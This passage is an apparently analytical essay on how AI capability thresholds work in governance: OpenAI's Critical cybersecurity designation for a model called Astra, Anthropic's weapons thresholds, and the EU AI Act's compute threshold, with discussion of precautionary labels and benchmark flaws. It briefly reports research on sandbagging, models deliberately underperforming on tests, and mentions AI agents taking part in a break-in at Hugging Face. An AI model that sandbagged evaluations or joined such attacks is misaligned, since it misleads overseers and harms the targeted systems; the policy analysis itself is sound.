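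OpenAI's new safeguards affected both Astra's developers and its users. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its saved versions and monitoring of its tool use. OpenAI also restricted access to the strongest hacking functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may flag legitimate activity as misuse and interrupt tasks unrelated to security. A programmer who uses Astra through ChatGPT may have to approve a flagged action, but when software calls Astra directly, the task stops.

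A model designated Critical could still be released. Two days after Astra was given that designation, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. In Searle's terms, the status brought duties to protect the model, and OpenAI judged that it had met them.

The class is also a poor guide to which models have already done harm. According to OpenAI, Astra took no part in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Astra was the first model designated Critical, so the agents that did take part all belonged to lower classes or to none.

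### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached one threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not a higher one, which concerns help with novel weapons. Here too, the company wrote the thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them.

Two thresholds divide models into three classes, forming an ordinal scale. Opus 5.5 is in the middle class, which could also include a model that is far more helpful to a weapon-maker or one that barely passes the lower threshold. Test scores cannot place a model automatically, because a model may answer expert questions well and still make little difference to a beginner in a laboratory. Anthropic has to judge whether the evidence amounts to the kind of help that each threshold describes.

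The three arrangements differ in who has the last word and in what happens next.

| Arrangement | What people measure | What they judge | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 | Training computation and, where a case is disputed, benchmark results and other evidence | Whether the model matches the most advanced ones and presents systemic risk | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts | Legal duties to test and protect the model, with fines |
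| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Performance in hacking tests | Whether the model could attack many well-defended systems by itself | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards and limited access |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | Performance in tests of relevant knowledge and assistance | Whether the model gives the kind of help a threshold describes | Anthropic | The safeguards its policy attaches to the thresholds reached |

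### Whether a precaution measures anything

When OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it had not measured Astra at that level. Its statement reflected the limits of its evidence as well as Astra's abilities.

Suppose the threshold on some scale is 100. After a week of tests, evaluators estimate model A's ability at 80, with a plausible range from 55 to 105. After three months of tests, they estimate model B's at 85, with a range from 80 to 90. A precautionary rule would put only A in the dangerous class, because its range extends past 100, even though B is probably the more capable model. If further tests narrowed A's range to between 75 and 85, A would leave the class even though the model itself had not changed.

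A precautionary label still carries some information about a model's ability, because a model gets one only if it is good enough that the available tests can't rule out the higher level. Evaluators could easily rule out Critical for a model that can barely write a working program. The label reflects both a rough measurement of ability and the evaluators' uncertainty, and readers can't separate the two unless the company also publishes its evidence.

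Acting on such a label can be reasonable. If using safeguards means a loss of one unit whether or not they are needed, and going without them when they are needed means a loss of 20, it makes sense to use them whenever the chance of needing them is above 5%. Different estimates of these losses would justify a different cut-off. The phrase "cannot rule out" does not specify that cut-off, and strictly speaking, almost nothing can be ruled out.

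A precautionary rule also gives a company a reason to test well. If it tests badly, it can't rule out the higher class and has to pay for safeguards it may not need. Under a rule that requires proof of danger, bad testing would keep the model in the lower class. The incentive weakens if the safeguards are cheap or the higher class is good publicity, because the company can then accept that class and skip the tests.

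Mixing precautionary labels with firm ones can distort a trend. In February, OpenAI first treated a model as High on its cybersecurity scale as a precaution, without waiting for certainty. Its Critical label on 1 September was a finding, so the seven months between the two labels don't show how long models took to climb a level. It is more comparable to measure from February to early August, when OpenAI first could not exclude Critical. Even that six-month gap is not a measured rate of progress, since nobody has shown how far apart the two levels are.

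A negative result needs the same care. "Not reached" may mean that the tests showed the model was below the threshold, or only that they did not show that it had reached the threshold.

### The case for a fixed line

Before Britain introduced a blood-alcohol limit in 1967, prosecutors had to prove that drink had impaired the driver's ability. The limit gave the police something to measure and drivers a level they could stay well below. Article 51 of the EU AI Act gives AI companies a similar advantage by setting a threshold for the computation used in training. A company can't know a model's benchmark score until there is a model to test. But it plans its computation long before training ends, so it can know in advance that it will pass 10²⁵ operations and prepare for the duties that follow.

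A fixed computation threshold is also easier to enforce, because the Commission can ask how many chips a company used and for how long. Two honest experts may disagree somewhat about the total, but much less than about whether a model's capabilities "match" those of its best competitor.

Training computation is also harder for companies to manipulate than benchmark scores. Companies normally want high scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI. Once a high score brings legal duties, however, a company may prefer a low one. The paper also mentions research in which people deliberately made models underperform on tests, known as sandbagging. A company can hardly make a finished training run smaller, although it can misreport the run or stop training just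 below the legal threshold.

### How a proxy gets out of date

A fixed computation threshold can miss capable models and include unremarkable ones, because the relation between computation and ability changes. Suppose developers find ways every year to reach the same ability with half the computation. A model as capable as one that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would need about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, an eighth of the threshold, so the presumption would not apply to it. Meanwhile, companies with more chips train bigger models, and many of these pass the threshold without being close to the most advanced.

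The second problem had become pressing by the spring of 2026. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an article for the news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Each provider can try to show that its model is an exception. But if exceptions become common, officials have to compare capabilities case by case, which the presumption was meant to spare them.

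Recital 111 of the EU AI Act describes computation as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and calls for benchmarks to supplement it. It also requires that thresholds and benchmarks be strong predictors of capability and of the associated risk. No experiment can refute the class, because the law defines it, but researchers can test whether models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are more capable or more dangerous than those below. If they aren't, the threshold is bad policy, though still valid law. Changing the threshold often would keep it accurate but would sacrifice the predictability that made it attractive.

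### Who writes the tests

If regulators turn to benchmarks instead, they have to decide whose benchmarks to use. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and officials talk about AI evaluations as though they were technical standards, which gives the tests unearned authority. A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something technical, such as checking a medical device. Subject experts develop it, and a recognised body usually approves it. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has voting rules, requires a balance of interested parties and has procedures for dealing with objections.

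AI evaluations mostly have no such history. A company or research group releases one, often without consulting the people it affects, and others may or may not adopt it. Abdu and Jacobs also point out that other fields agree on a standard before evaluating products against it, while in AI the evaluations come first and take the place of a standard that nobody has agreed on. They see this in the American government's AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with evaluations at the centre of its work.

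The company thresholds fit this criticism well. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, built the model, judged the evidence and chose the safeguards. Customers also learned from the designation that Astra was exceptionally good at hacking, and Abdu and Jacobs observe that companies use evaluations for both marketing and governance. But the designation led OpenAI to slow Astra's release and accept safeguards that interrupt its customers' work, so the rule constrained the company to some extent, even though the company had written it. Outsiders can't see how often a company considers a borderline model and leaves it in the lower class.

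Some of their evidence is weaker. They quote testimony to the US Senate in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared AI with cars and aeroplanes and said that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy". They read this as a case for delaying regulation. In the passage they quote, Amodei asks for money for research on measurement, so that a system of testing and auditing will work. He doesn't say there that regulation should wait, though a listener might well conclude that it should.

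Abdu and Jacobs don't think that giving evaluations the form of standards would solve the problem, since it might only make them look more neutral. Industry has captured standards bodies before, and from about the 1980s small groups of firms avoided slow public deliberation by writing standards among themselves. Before anyone builds a test, Abdu and Jacobs want public bodies to decide what an AI system should achieve, with help from experts on the harm in question and from the people it would affect. For a test of hacking, that would mean consulting hospital and power-grid operators as well as AI researchers. This would take several years, which is too long if a model due out next month needs a threshold.

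The Commission has to apply Article 51, and researchers at its own Joint Research Centre have warned about the faults of benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications on these faults from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. The faults include poor documentation, contaminated data, doubtful construct validity and manipulated results. One study they cite found that over 70% of the datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other areas of research. A regulator who adopts a popular benchmark may likewise be using a test built for another purpose.

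The review can't show how common these faults are, because it covers only publications whose main subject was criticism of benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues found them by starting from the 2021 paper by Raji and colleagues and following its references and the later papers that cite it. They left out papers that introduce or simply use a benchmark, and acknowledge this as a central limitation. The review is still a useful list of what an official should check before giving a benchmark legal force.

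They also report growing concern about the use of benchmarks "to define and measure what is safe or unsafe". A law could define "safe" for its own purposes as passing a named benchmark. A company whose model passed would then have met its legal duty, even if the model later injured someone.

The European Commission doesn't have to rely entirely on the companies' results. Article 92 of the Act, which it cites in a 2026 regulation, lets it evaluate general-purpose models itself. It could then keep its test tasks private, as Truong and colleagues propose, although companies would reasonably want to know in advance what they had to pass.
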